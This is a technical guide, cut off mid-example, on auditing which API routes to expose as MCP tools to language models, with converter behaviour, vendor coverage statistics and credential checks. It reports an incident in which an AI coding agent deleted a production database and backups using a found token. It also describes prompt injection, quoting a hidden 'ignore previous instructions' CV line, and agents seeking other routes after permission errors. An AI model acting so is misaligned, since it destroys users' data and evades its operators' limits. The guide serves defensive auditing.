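# Auditing which web API routes to expose as tools to a language model

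## How a web API route becomes a tool for a language model

A route audit is a review in which a developer decides, before connecting a language model to a web application, which of the application's functions the model will be able to use. The audit is needed because some software makes the connection automatically, turning every function the application offers to other programs into one the model may use. An online shop connected this way lets the model look up an order and usually also delete a customer.

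A web application's API, or application programming interface, is the part that other programs use. A program sends the API a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers also use. The request contains a method, which is a verb such as GET or DELETE, and a path such as `/customers/4182`. A route is a method joined to a path pattern. For example, `GET /customers/{id}` and `DELETE /customers/{id}` are two different routes, where `{id}` stands for any customer's number. Each route has a handler, the code that processes its requests. Many APIs come with an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable file that lists the routes with their parameters, responses and security requirements. The OpenAPI term for a route is "operation", and much other documentation uses "endpoint".

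Two properties of HTTP methods, safety and idempotence, matter to an audit. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. DELETE is idempotent because once a request has removed a customer record, repeating the request has no further intended effect. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, marks GET as safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent only.

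A route can be safe or idempotent, as the HTTP standard defines those terms, and still do harm. A GET route that returns every customer's home address counts as safe, and an idempotent DELETE route still deletes the record on the first call. HTTP also doesn't enforce either property, so both depend on how the developer writes the handler. If the handler for `GET /customers/{id}/close` closes the account, the server will run it even though GET is supposed to be safe.

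### Tools and the protocol that carries them

A language model produces text, and it can act on other systems only when a program around it offers tools. A tool is a named function with a description and an input schema that defines its arguments. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the program runs the function and returns the result. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to carry out a task.

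Most such programs now use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, calls the protocol the de facto standard. Under MCP, a tool server offers the tools. A client, such as the connection-handling part of a chat application or coding assistant, fetches the list with a `tools/list` message and runs a tool with `tools/call`.

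*Tools* (2026), a page of the current Model Context Protocol specification, defines fields for a tool's name, display title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and optional annotations about its behaviour. A client must treat these annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server. There is no field for an HTTP method, a path or the permission that the underlying operation requires.

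### What a converter copies and what it drops

A converter is software that generates tools from an OpenAPI description or from an application's own routes. The job looks easy, as Stainless' *Lessons from complex OpenAPI spec to MCP server conversions* explains, because OpenAPI and MCP both describe parameters in the same notation, JSON Schema. (Stainless, which builds converters, found it a good deal harder in practice.) Here is a route from an imaginary shop as an OpenAPI description might record it:

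```yaml
/customers/{id}:
  delete:
    operationId: delete_customer
    description: Delete a customer and all of their orders.
    parameters:
      - name: id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: { type: integer }
    security:
      - staffLogin: [customers.write]
```

And here, in its essentials, is the tool that a converter would make of it:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_customer",
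  "description": "Delete a customer and all of their orders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "id": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["id"]
  }
}
```

The tool keeps the route's name, description and parameter. The tool server keeps the method and path so that it can send the request, but it doesn't pass them to the model or the client. The tool also omits the security entry, which restricted this route to staff with permission to change customer records. The model's only information about the danger of the call is whatever the developer wrote in the description, probably for other developers and probably years earlier.

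Handwritten tools can stay just as close to the route. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published tool servers, compares GitHub's route for searching repositories with the corresponding tool in GitHub's own server. The parameters, their types and their permitted values matched almost word for word, and the tool simply passed the call on to the API.

The way a converter copies route names can mislead an auditor who works from the tool list alone. FastMCP, a widely used converter, takes a tool's name from the `operationId` up to the first double underscore, cuts it to 56 characters, and adds a number if two names collide. When the developer supplies no identifier, the web framework FastAPI generates one that ends in the HTTP method, which FastMCP then drops. In FastMCP's example, `get_user_users__user_id__get` becomes `get_user_users`. If a developer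 had given the same function name to the handlers that read and delete a customer, the names of the two tools would differ only by a number.

When a model supplies an argument that the route does not declare, FastMCP by default logs a warning, drops the argument and sends the request anyway. A model that added `dry_run: true` to a deletion request could therefore cause a real deletion when the API does not support dry runs. FastMCP also has a stricter setting that makes such calls fail. Another converter, FastAPI-MCP from tadata-org, has by default included only the successful response in a tool's description, leaving out any documented error responses.

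### Every route, unless the developer says otherwise

According to its current documentation, FastMCP converts every endpoint in the OpenAPI description into a tool by default. Versions before 2.8.0 turned GET routes into "resources", which in MCP are items of data for a client to read. The maintainers changed this solely because most clients supported only tools, so the default does not imply that the routes are fit for a model to call.

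LiteLLM also converts every route by default. According to its *MCP from OpenAPI Specs*, a developer who enters an API's address and the location of its description gets all of the API's endpoints as tools. Lists of allowed and disallowed tools are optional. Both products therefore leave out routes only if someone configures them to. A route that a colleague adds to the API next month will ordinarily become a tool the next time the server loads the description, even if no one has considered whether it should.

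*api2mcp* (2026), a small Go package, has the opposite default, producing read-only tools unless the developer chooses otherwise. The rationale is that choosing what to expose is the difficult part of the work. An auditor should therefore check the default for the converter and version in use.

Few people defend converting every route as a finished design. FastMCP's documentation recommends automatic conversion only for prototypes, on the grounds that models perform much better with a selected set of tools. Thoughtworks' *Naive API-to-MCP conversion* (2025), an entry in the consultancy's regular technology review, also advises against the practice and warns that APIs, especially internal ones, often expose sensitive data or permit destructive operations.

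### The path of one call

Suppose the imaginary shop has converted its whole API, and a support worker types a request to remove the duplicate record for a customer named Ortega. The client, which has already fetched the tool list, passes the tools' names, descriptions and schemas to the model along with the request. The model first calls a search tool, which returns two records. It then picks number 4182 as the duplicate and writes a call to `delete_customer` with `id` set to 4182.

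At this point the client may stop and ask the support worker to confirm. The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and the protocol cannot make a client comply. The NSA paper reports that some implementations do not support such approvals.

If nobody objects, the client sends a `tools/call` message to the tool server. Over a network, this message is an HTTP POST to the server's address, whichever API route the tool calls. The sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the current version is `POST /mcp`, with the tool's name in a header. A firewall rule that blocks DELETE requests would not stop this message, but one that blocks the tool's name could.

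The tool server now looks up the route, puts 4182 into the path, attaches a credential and sends `DELETE /customers/4182` to the API. In FastMCP, the developer configures authentication on the HTTP client that the generated tools use, and FastMCP does not forward the incoming request's `Authorization` or `Cookie` headers. The API therefore checks the tool server's permissions, not the support worker's, unless the developer arranges otherwise.

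The API deletes the record and replies. The tool server wraps the reply in a tool result, the client passes it to the model, and the model tells the support worker that the duplicate is gone. If the API had refused, the error would have returned by the same path. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This is sensible for a badly formatted date, but an error about a missing permission can prompt the agent to look for another way to complete the task.

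### Why an acceptable route can make an unsafe tool

A route may have run for years without trouble because people reached it through a user interface that took precautions. For example, the interface might show the delete button only to managers and ask them to type the customer's name before proceeding. A tool made from the route bypasses the interface, so it lacks these precautions unless the route's handler also enforces them.

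An April 2026 incident at the hosting company Railway shows that an API route can lack a safeguard that the dashboard has. An AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. It also deleted all the volume-level backups, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a storage volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and gave the API the same delay. The agent had called the API directly with an access token it found on the user's machine, so no converter was at fault, but a tool generated from that API operation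 would also have lacked the delay.

Scripts have always called APIs without a screen in between, as deployment scripts did with Railway's API. But a programmer writes a script's sequence of calls in advance, and colleagues can review it. An agent chooses each call while it works, based on its own reading of the task, which can be wrong. Nobody had told the agent in the Railway case to delete a database. By Abdelwahab's account, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

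Outsiders can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Developers try to train models to resist this, or to mark for them which text is data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that the underlying technology does not distinguish data from instructions. The centre suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning someone with real authority whom an outsider can trick into using it.

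Auditors therefore cannot judge routes entirely one by one. In the shop, customers write the order notes, so a customer can put an instruction in one. A model that reads the note through a seemingly harmless tool could then follow the instruction by calling `delete_customer`, if that tool is on the same list. It is less clear how often this happens outside demonstrations. Practitioners have put prompt injection at the top of the risk list of OWASP, a software security non-profit, for three years running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded cases are relatively few. The ranking reflects expert judgement about what could go wrong and does not measure losses.

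Twilio, which sells messaging APIs, offers a workable approach in its post *Rogue Agents*, which is to treat the model as an untrusted client, like a browser. An online shop, for example, should accept an item number from the customer's browser and look up the price itself, rather than trust a price the browser sends. A route written for trusted colleagues may lack such checks, and converting it into a tool will not add them.

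### The question an audit answers

For each route, the auditor decides whether a model should be able to call it and, if so, with which arguments, under whose authority and with whose agreement. This decision has four possible outcomes.

Exposing a route means offering it as a tool largely unchanged, which might suit a search of the shop's public catalogue. Narrowing a route means offering a tool that can do less than the route can. If `PATCH /customers/{id}` accepts a change to any field of a customer's record, including the credit limit, the tool might accept only a new delivery address. Gating a route means letting the model call it but requiring approval before the call runs, so that a refund, for example, waits until a member of staff has seen the amount and the recipient. Withholding a route means making no tool for it. Withholding is the only one of the four options that does not depend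 on the model's judgement, the quality of a check or an attentive person, but it blocks only access through the tool server. An agent that can run commands and find a token, as the one in the Railway case could, can still call the API directly.

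## Which routes published tool servers expose and omit

Vendors who write tool servers for their own APIs typically expose about a fifth of the routes, whereas converters such as FastMCP expose every route by default. An auditor can compare a proposed tool list with the vendors' choices, but these are weak evidence about which routes are safe. The main measurements come from the 2026 version of *From REST to MCP*, in which Mastouri and colleagues compared published servers with the APIs behind them.

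### Matching tools to routes

The sample is 116 servers from Anthropic's catalogue of official MCP servers in July 2025. Each had public source code on GitHub with at least ten stars, a rough sign of interest, and a vendor that documents a REST API. REST is the usual style of web API, in which paths identify things such as customers and methods act on them. Two servers build their tools from each user's configuration, so the researchers could not list those tools. Of the remaining 114 servers, 87 worked entirely through the vendor's REST API and 14 worked partly through it.

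In 80 of the 87 servers, every tool passes the model's arguments to the API and returns the response, with little or no other logic. Only 111 of the 2,436 tools on those 80 servers use code generated from an OpenAPI description, so converters produced few of these tool lists. Only three of the 87 servers add controls such as rate limits or response cleaning. Apart from the permissions attached to its credential, a server without such controls restricts a model mainly by having no tool for a route.

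To measure what the servers left out, the researchers used OpenAPI descriptions as full lists of each vendor's routes. They found descriptions for 42 servers, containing 6,966 routes in all. They then matched each tool to the routes it calls. Many tools reach the API through a software library that hides the method and path, so the researchers matched mostly by meaning, comparing a tool's name, description and parameters with each route's summary, method and path. Where they could, they used addresses in the code to rule out wrong matches.

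Three of the researchers matched tools to routes by hand for ten randomly chosen servers, with 298 tools and 857 routes. Before they discussed their differences, the sets of routes they had picked for a tool overlapped by 0.89 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then gave their guidelines to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and checked its matches against the ones they had agreed on. On average per tool, 90% of the routes the model picked were correct (its precision), and it found 84% of the correct routes (its recall). It picked exactly the right set for 78% of tools. The model then matched tools to routes for the remaining 32 servers on its own.

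The model matched roughly one tool in five to its routes incorrectly in some respect. A route that the model missed counts as omitted unless another tool also covers it, so the study may slightly understate exposure. Errors of this size matter little when comparing a category at 5% with one at 70%, but someone who wants to know whether a particular server can delete a particular thing has to read that server's code.

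### How much of an API becomes tools

The study's basic measure is coverage, calculated for one API at a time:

```text
coverage = routes matched to at least one tool
           -----------------------------------
           all routes in the OpenAPI description
```

Across the 42 APIs, median coverage is 19%. The mean is higher, at 32.4%, because a few servers expose nearly every route and five expose all of them.

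Coverage depends heavily on the size of the API. Median coverage is 68% for the ten smallest APIs, which have up to 25 routes each, and 6% for the eight largest, which have more than 300. The median does not fall steadily with size. It is 14% in the next-to-smallest group and 19% in the next-to-largest, but these groups have only 11 and 13 APIs, so the difference means little.

Vendors could produce much the same pattern without judging any route dangerous. The median REST-backed server has 18 tools. If every vendor stopped at about 20 tools, each calling one route, coverage would be 80% for an API with 25 routes and under 7% for one with 300. Low coverage of a large API may only mean that the vendor kept the tool list to a reasonable length.

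Users of these servers usually have to accept every tool the vendor selected. Of the 87 REST-backed servers, 64 (73.6%) have no setting for enabling or disabling individual tools. The 23 that have one tend to be larger, with a median of 35 tools compared with 16 for the rest.

### Which kinds of route vendors leave out

Mastouri and colleagues labelled each route in two ways. The structural labels come directly from the OpenAPI description. GET routes count as read-only, POST, PUT and PATCH routes as mutating, and DELETE routes as destructive. The destructive label is crude, because a POST route that empties a database counts only as mutating. According to API Evangelist (2026), software that generates tools also has to infer from the method whether a call is destructive, because OpenAPI has no field for it.

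Semantic labels describe what a route is for. OpenAPI descriptions group routes under tags, and the researchers clustered tags with similar meanings and named each cluster. Twelve categories each appeared in at least ten APIs. Together they contain at most 2,662 of the 6,966 routes, so more than 60% of routes have no semantic category.

To see whether vendors favour a category, the study divides the category's coverage by the coverage of the whole API. The result is the category's lift:

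```text
lift = coverage within the category
       ----------------------------
       coverage of the whole API
```

A lift of 1 means the vendor exposes the category at the same rate as the API's routes overall. If a server exposes 20 of an API's 100 routes but only one of its ten DELETE routes, the lift for DELETE is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5.

Together, the 42 API descriptions contain 867 DELETE routes, of which about 57 became tools, a coverage of 0.0657. Across routes of every kind, coverage was 0.145 (1,013 of 6,966). The ratio of the two is 0.45, so a DELETE route was less than half as likely as the average route to become a tool.

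The study's own lift for DELETE is 0.63 because it calculates a lift for each API and then averages the results. This macro average counts every API equally whatever its size, so it describes a typical vendor. A micro average pools the routes first, so large APIs dominate and the result describes a typical route. Suppose one API exposes two of its four DELETE routes and another exposes two of its 96. The macro average of their coverage is about 26%, and the micro average is 4%.

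The table gives both averages for the categories that matter most to an audit, with listing and analytics routes for comparison. Omission is one minus coverage. The numbers of exposed routes are calculated from the published rates. A route can belong to several categories.

| Category | APIs | Routes | Exposed (about) | Macro omission | Micro omission | Macro lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 17 | 201 | 11 | 94.4% | 94.5% | 0.27 |
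| Authorization | 15 | 209 | 12 | 95.5% | 94.3% | 0.34 |
| Settings and configuration | 11 | 117 | 3 | 90.4% | 97.4% | 0.15 |
| User management | 17 | 242 | 10 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 0.40 |
| Key management | 11 | 88 | 11 | 86.9% | 87.5% | 0.53 |
| Deletion (DELETE method) | 32 | 867 | 57 | 79.6% | 93.4% | 0.63 |
| Listing | 40 | 1,538 | 284 | 58.8% | 81.5% | 1.45 |
| Analytics | 15 | 186 | 135 | 58.9% | 27.4% | 1.50 |
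| All routes | 42 | 6,966 | 1,013 | 67.6% | 85.5% | 1.00 |

Vendors clearly avoid exposing routes in the administrative categories, but few avoid them completely. Official servers expose about a dozen authorization routes and 11 key management routes to models. The average API that has DELETE routes exposes about a fifth of them, which is higher than the micro-averaged rate.

The servers are also far from read-only. About 663 of the exposed routes use GET, 293 use POST, PUT or PATCH, and 57 use DELETE, so roughly a third use a method meant for something other than reading, though some of the POST routes will be searches. Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *MCP In Practice* that most MCP servers support both reading and writing.

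A category of routes can look favored or neglected depending on how coverage is averaged. Event and workflow management has the highest lift of any category, 2.24, and Mastouri and colleagues count it among those that vendors prefer to expose. Yet its pooled coverage is only 9.4%, compared with 14.5% for all routes. Some vendors expose these routes at a far higher rate than the rest of their API, but most such routes are not exposed. An auditor who cites the study to justify exposing a workflow route should know both the lift and the pooled coverage.

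### A filter built from the omissions

The researchers also used the omission rates to build an automatic filter for their own converter, AutoMCP. The filter is meant to shorten tool lists, because a large API can generate hundreds of tools, more than a model can choose among reliably. Since it drops the kinds of route that vendors usually omit, an auditor might be tempted to use it as a safety check.

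The filter works in two steps. First, it lists every category whose macro or micro omission rate is above the 75th percentile for that rate across categories. The researchers report that six categories qualify: authentication, authorization, settings, user management, deprecated routes and DELETE routes. GPT-4.1 then assigns semantic labels to each route from its tags, and the filter removes a route only if all of these labels are on the list. Structural labels such as "needs authentication" presumably do not count, since nearly every route has one and counting them would prevent almost all removals. On a test set of 77 APIs, the filter removed 1,636 of 8,890 routes, or 18.4%.

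Key management is not on the list, although vendors omit seven in eight of its routes. The all-labels rule makes this worse. "API keys" is a typical tag for both authentication and key management, so a route for creating an API key might well receive both labels. The route would be excluded if it had only the authentication label, but the key management label keeps it in.

The exclusion of key management also depends on how the threshold is set and applied. The written rule uses one percentile across all the categories and includes any category whose rate equals it. With the published macro rates, the threshold is 0.8687, which is exactly the rate for key management, so that category joins the list. The six reported categories result only if the structural and semantic categories have separate thresholds and a category's rate must be strictly higher than its threshold.

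DELETE routes can avoid removal in the same way. A route such as `DELETE /databases/{id}` would probably be labelled "data/storage", which is not on the list, so it appears to be kept. The catch-all label "Other", for routes that fit no category, isn't on the list either. In the imaginary shop, `DELETE /orders/{id}` would probably be labelled "inventory" or "Other", and the model could then delete orders. Meanwhile, a GET route that returns a colleague's display name, labelled only as user management, would probably be removed.

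The all-labels rule is meant to keep routes that serve several purposes, which is reasonable for a filter that aims to shorten lists. A safety filter needs the opposite rule, which holds a route back for review if even one of its labels is worrying. The evaluation measured only how much the lists shrank and whether a later step, which merges pairs of routes that read data into one tool, preserved their behaviour. It did not check whether dangerous routes remained. GitHub's description yields 1,114 tools before filtering and merging and 789 afterwards, so a person would still have many tools to review.

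### Why vendors leave routes out

Mastouri and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects deliberate curation. They argue that if vendors had omitted routes at random, every category would have a lift near 1. This does show that the selection is not random. API size alone cannot explain the pattern either, because lift compares each category with the same API's overall coverage.

However, the argument doesn't establish the vendors' motive. Vendors omit 95% of deprecated routes, about the same share as for authentication routes, presumably because the deprecated routes are obsolete. They might leave out settings routes because customers seldom change settings, or login routes because the tool server has already logged in. The researchers did not ask the developers why they omitted routes. Some vendors have published their reasons, which vary widely.

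Some omissions seem to be precautions. The content platform Enterspeed, whose server has 40 tools, says it deliberately left out deletion, reading or regenerating access keys on demand, and bulk deployment. The server cannot send DELETE requests, and it can send only the create and update requests on a fixed allowlist. Several of those updates share a path with a deletion, so the allowlist has to specify the method as well as the path. Even so, one tool unpublishes a schema without a confirmation step, and another creates a credential that can read the customer's content, though the tool doesn't return the key to the model.

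Google's server for Google Cloud accepts command lines instead of calls to individual routes. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server* lists commands for login, configuration and service accounts among those excluded "due to security standards and inapplicability", but does not specify which reason applies to which command. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* warns that the tool can delete resources such as virtual machines, and one of the sample uses in the documentation is changing who has access to a dataset. A security team that treated Google's exclusions as a complete list of dangerous operations would miss deletions and access changes.

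HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, restricts data instead of routes. If a customer turns on the Sensitive Data setting, HubSpot blocks emails, call records, notes and conversations from its MCP server, while the ordinary API still provides them. This restriction doesn't show up in coverage figures, because the tool and the route both still exist.

Notion, which makes workspace software, has cited data safety for limits on its first tool server and usability for the design of its replacement. The README for the first server, which is open source, says that users cannot delete databases through it but warns that some risk to their data remains. Notion no longer actively maintains that server, according to its *Hosting a local MCP server*. Sinder, in *Notion’s hosted MCP server*, explains that making one tool per endpoint used too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes,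 and served agents poorly. For the replacement, Notion therefore rewrote some tools around what an agent would want to do and kept others as plain wrappers.

Other vendors also cite usability. Neon, a database company, argues that REST APIs offer small operations, such as updating a field, while an agent works on whole tasks, such as onboarding a new customer. GitHub lets users turn off groups of tools, saying that a shorter list helps the model choose a tool and takes up less of its context, the text it can consider at once.

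Cloudflare's case comes closest to testing whether size or caution matters more. It used to publish separate servers for individual products, and these could not keep up with an API of over 2,500 endpoints. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a replacement with just two tools, one that searches the OpenAPI description and one that runs code the model writes to call the API. Together they reach every endpoint using about 1,000 tokens, where a tool for each endpoint would have used 1.17 million. Once it no longer had to list each endpoint as a tool, Cloudflare exposed them all, and it now relies on the permissions a user grants when connecting. For this vendor at least, the earlier gaps seem to have had more to do with size than with caution.

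Chi argues in *Why Official MCP Servers Are Thin* that vendors expose only the safest, mostly read-only part of their APIs because they have not settled authorization, meaning how an agent should act on a user's behalf inside a company. This is an opinion from the software company Archestra, and its main example is Slack's server. The 2026 figures include many routes that write data, which is evidence against the claim that vendors expose mostly read-only routes. If Chi is still right about the cause, vendors will expose more routes as they solve the problem, and an auditor will be able to infer little about future omissions from current ones.

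Some vendors offer deletion tools and let the customer decide whether to enable them. Salesforce's *Standard MCP Servers Reference* lists one server that only reads records, one that creates and updates them, and one that only deletes them. All are off until an administrator enables them. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, sorts tools into permission groups such as read, write, delete and manage. To save context, Atlassian's server initially lists only a few primary tools and lets the client discover the others later. The list a client receives on connecting can therefore be much shorter than the full list of tools available to the model.

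The number of tools can also mislead when several are merged into one. GitHub (2025) merged four tools for reviewing code changes into `pull_request_review_write`, which takes the desired action as a parameter. The model can still do everything it could before, including delete a pending review, but the new tool's name doesn't mention deletion.

A company auditing its own API should be careful about copying vendors' choices. The 2026 study covers official servers that had attracted some public interest by July 2025, and it cautions that the results may not hold for private ones. Vendors also choose tools for thousands of customers they don't know, while a company connecting its own support desk knows who will use the tools and may have good reason to expose a route that most vendors withhold. The comparison is most useful for finding routes that need an explanation. If a proposed tool list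 includes a route for changing permissions, which vendors omit about 95% of the time, somebody should be able to explain why it is there. For servers that come from outside, *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends checking which operations the server exposes instead of assuming that it matches the API. For a tool like Cloudflare's `execute`, this means checking the credential's permissions, because the tool's name and schema show almost nothing about what it can reach.

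## Listing every route and the authority behind it

An audit begins with a complete list of the routes a model could call, because nobody decides whether to expose a route that isn't on the list. Each entry also needs to identify the credential the tool server sends with the request. The tool list doesn't show this credential, which determines whose orders a call can read or whose account it can close.

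### Three incomplete lists

The framework's live route table, which the running application uses to match each request to a handler, is usually the best starting point. Many frameworks print it with one command, such as `flask routes` or Laravel's `php artisan route:list`. For Drupal, a content management system, a module by the developer mingsong adds one command that lists API routes and another that checks them for open access or missing access requirements. A route table includes undocumented routes, but it covers only one application. If the shop's payment service runs as a separate program behind the same web address, the auditor needs that program's table too.

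The OpenAPI description has more detail about each route, but it often leaves routes out. Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, found that the reference description of CTFd, software for running security competitions, omitted 79 of the 215 registered routes because it covered only paths under `/api/v1`. They also cite earlier work that used a tool called Respector to find 228 routes missing from developer-written descriptions.

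The reply to a `tools/list` message is the most direct evidence of which tools a client can see. The auditor should get it from the deployed server, because reading the server's code is less reliable. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts tools from server code. The program missed about 6% of the 321 tools in a sample of 50 Python projects. A long list can arrive in several pages, and the auditor has to request all of them.

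### Matching the lists

The same route is written differently in the three lists, so the auditor first converts every entry to a common form by adding any prefix from the server address and replacing parameter names with a blank. The auditor has to get each tool's method and path from the tool server's code or the converter's internal records.

```text
route table   DELETE /api/customers/<int:customer_id>
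description   delete /customers/{id}     (server address ends in /api)
tool list     delete_customer            (code calls DELETE /api/customers/{id})
common form   DELETE /api/customers/{}
```

One tool may need several entries. Mastouri and colleagues found that 99 of 968 tools call more than one route. For example, a single GitHub tool for managing notification subscriptions can send GET, PUT or DELETE requests.

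The auditor then compares the lists. Each mismatch has a likely explanation and calls for a different next step:

| Route table | Description | Tool list | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary exposed route | Review it |
| Yes | Yes | No | A filter or setting removed it | Find and record the setting |
| Yes | No | No | Undocumented or old route | Ask its owner whether anyone needs it |
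| Yes | No | Yes | Handwritten tool, or a converter that reads the application itself | Read the handler |
| No | Yes | Yes | Another application serves it, or it no longer exists | Find out which application answers |
| No | Yes | No | Outdated documentation, or another application serves it | Check before dismissing it |
| No | No | Yes | The tool calls another company's API, a database or a command line | Read the tool's code |

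### Routes that are easy to miss

Developers can mount one application inside another. In FastAPI, `app.mount("/admin", admin_app)` passes every request under `/admin` to a separate application. The main application's route table has one entry for `/admin`, and its API description has none. A route such as `DELETE /admin/users/{id}` appears only in the mounted application's table, as `DELETE /users/{id}`, so the auditor has to open each mounted application and add the prefix to its routes.

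Spring Boot and Flask both let a developer register a handler without naming an HTTP method. Flask then assumes GET, while Spring Boot's `@RequestMapping` accepts every method. If a Spring Boot handler at `/customers/{id}/archive` has no stated method, a GET request archives the customer. A filter that admits only GET routes could admit this one. The auditor should list such a route under every method it accepts.

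Old and undocumented routes often survive because removing them might break something. For example, `/v1/customers/{id}` may still be available but lack a permission check that developers added to `/v2/customers/{id}`. OWASP's 2023 list of API security risks, which Palo Alto Networks reproduces, lists "improper inventory management" ninth. A converter that reads only the API description won't turn an undocumented route into a tool, but a general-purpose tool that sends whatever request the model writes can still reach it.

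Tool lists can also differ between users. The two servers whose tools Mastouri and colleagues could not list, from the automation companies Make and Pipedream, generate tools from each user's configuration. For such servers, the auditor should request the tool list once for each role and each typical configuration, then combine the results. If users can create tools themselves, no list stays complete, and the auditor has to review the code that generates the tools and the limits it places on them.

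### What descriptions get wrong

Mastouri and colleagues generated tools from the descriptions of 77 APIs and ran a sample of 2,190 tools. Tools failed for 18 of the APIs (23%), and for 15 of those, all or most of the sampled tools failed. Eight of the 18, including GitHub and Stripe, had descriptions with missing or incorrect security declarations. Seven had unusable server addresses, and five required a header or token prefix that the description didn't mention. Some APIs had more than one of these faults.

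The descriptions of two APIs marked routes as public although the server required a login. Notion's, for example, had an empty security entry for `GET /v1/pages/{page_id}`, so the generated tool sent no credential and Notion refused the request.

For an audit, wrongly marking a route as public has worse consequences than a failed call. An auditor might approve the route, believing that anyone can already read its data. If the tool server attaches its credential to every request, as many do, the call succeeds and the tool returns private pages. When declarations are missing, a check that flags every route without a declared login requirement would flag the whole API, and the auditor would probably turn the check off.

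The most dangerous error is a description that lists a login requirement the server doesn't enforce. The experiment could not detect this, because an unnecessary credential doesn't make a call fail. Its failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how many supposedly protected routes are open.

Automatic repair helps a converter more than an auditor. Mastouri and colleagues' repair program, which compares descriptions with the vendor's documentation, found all eight faulty security declarations and corrected seven. It also broke some tools in three of the 59 APIs that had worked before, by adding login requirements to routes that were public or needed credentials only under certain conditions. Even a correct declaration only partly shows who may call a route. For example, a rule that only managers may refund more than £100 is normally in the application's code.

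### Recovering a description from code

If an API has no reliable description, software can produce one from the source code. *OOPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find pieces of routes in each file and then link the files. The linking is necessary because the full path may not appear in any single file. For example, the path `/a/c/f` may be split across three files if the first passes everything under `/a` to a second, which passes `/c` to a third, where a handler answers `/f`.

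On 12 APIs, OOPS identified routes with an average precision of 99.2% and an average recall of 98.5%. It missed only the login routes of two applications, one of which registered the route through a security filter instead of in the usual way. An auditor should expect other sensitive routes to be registered this way too.

Chen and colleagues also gave one agent the code and asked it to list the routes, as an auditor with a coding assistant might. On average it found only 55% of them, mainly because it stopped after reading some of the files. The test used GPT-5 mini, and current models would probably do better, but a list from an agent that stopped early still looks the same as a complete one.

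OOPS did less well when Mazhar and colleagues later tested it with a newer model on a larger set of 30 applications. It produced descriptions for 25 of them, and these contained 88% of the registered routes on average. For login requirements, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 out of 1. Login checks are often in middleware, shared code that runs before the handler, so they are hard to find by reading the handler.

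Mazhar and colleagues' own program, OASIS, reads an application's code and then sends requests to a running copy. It found 99% of registered routes across the 30 applications, at about one cent per route. On the 25 applications that OOPS could describe, OASIS scored 0.95 for login requirements. Reading the code found nearly all the routes, and the requests mostly added details about responses and access.

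To score the descriptions, the researchers used a separate program that tests a login requirement by sending a request without valid credentials. A human reviewer checked 250 of the program's verdicts and agreed with all of them. In 44 of these cases, a generated description listed a login requirement that the application did not enforce. An auditor can run the same test, but only on a disposable copy of the application, since some of the requests will change data.

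Replies can also be misleading. The reviewer checked 214 routes that had seemed to answer requests but were missing from the applications' own lists, and found that 76 did not exist. A redirect or a catch-all handler had replied instead. Part of the music server Koel sends refusals with a status code that means success, so a test that checks only the code would record a refusal as permission. The tests also used at most one account per application, so they could not show what other roles are allowed to do.

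No single list was complete in this study. For the forum software NodeBB, OASIS missed about 13% of the registered routes. It also reported routes that the application's own list lacked, and 22 of the 26 that the reviewer checked were real. An auditor should combine the lists and investigate the differences rather than choosing the longest.

### Whose authority a call carries

A tool server can send the API the end user's credential, a service key that all its users share, or an administrator's key. With the user's credential, the API can apply that person's permissions. A shared key gives every user the same permissions. A server may use an administrator's key only because the person who set it up already had one.

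The type of credential doesn't show whose it is. Of the 87 REST-backed servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined, 42 use an API key and only nine use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access. But 44 of the 87 run only as a local process, and the key on a person's own computer may well be their own. A company server could use the same key on behalf of hundreds of people.

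Converters tend to use one preset credential for everything. Mastouri and colleagues' generator reads credentials from a settings file, and *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes generated tools that do the same. To find out what the credential can do, the auditor traces it from the settings file to the account that issued it and looks up that account's role. If the API has a route that returns the caller's identity, such as `GET /me`, the auditor can confirm the answer by calling it with the tool server's credential.

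### How a call gets the wrong permission

A tool server can become a confused deputy, lending its authority to someone who lacks it, much as the NCSC warns that a model can. Suppose a trainee at the shop, who isn't allowed to issue refunds, asks the support agent for one. The tool server sends:

```http
POST /orders/7731/refund
Authorization: Bearer <tool server's shared key>

{"amount": 480}
```

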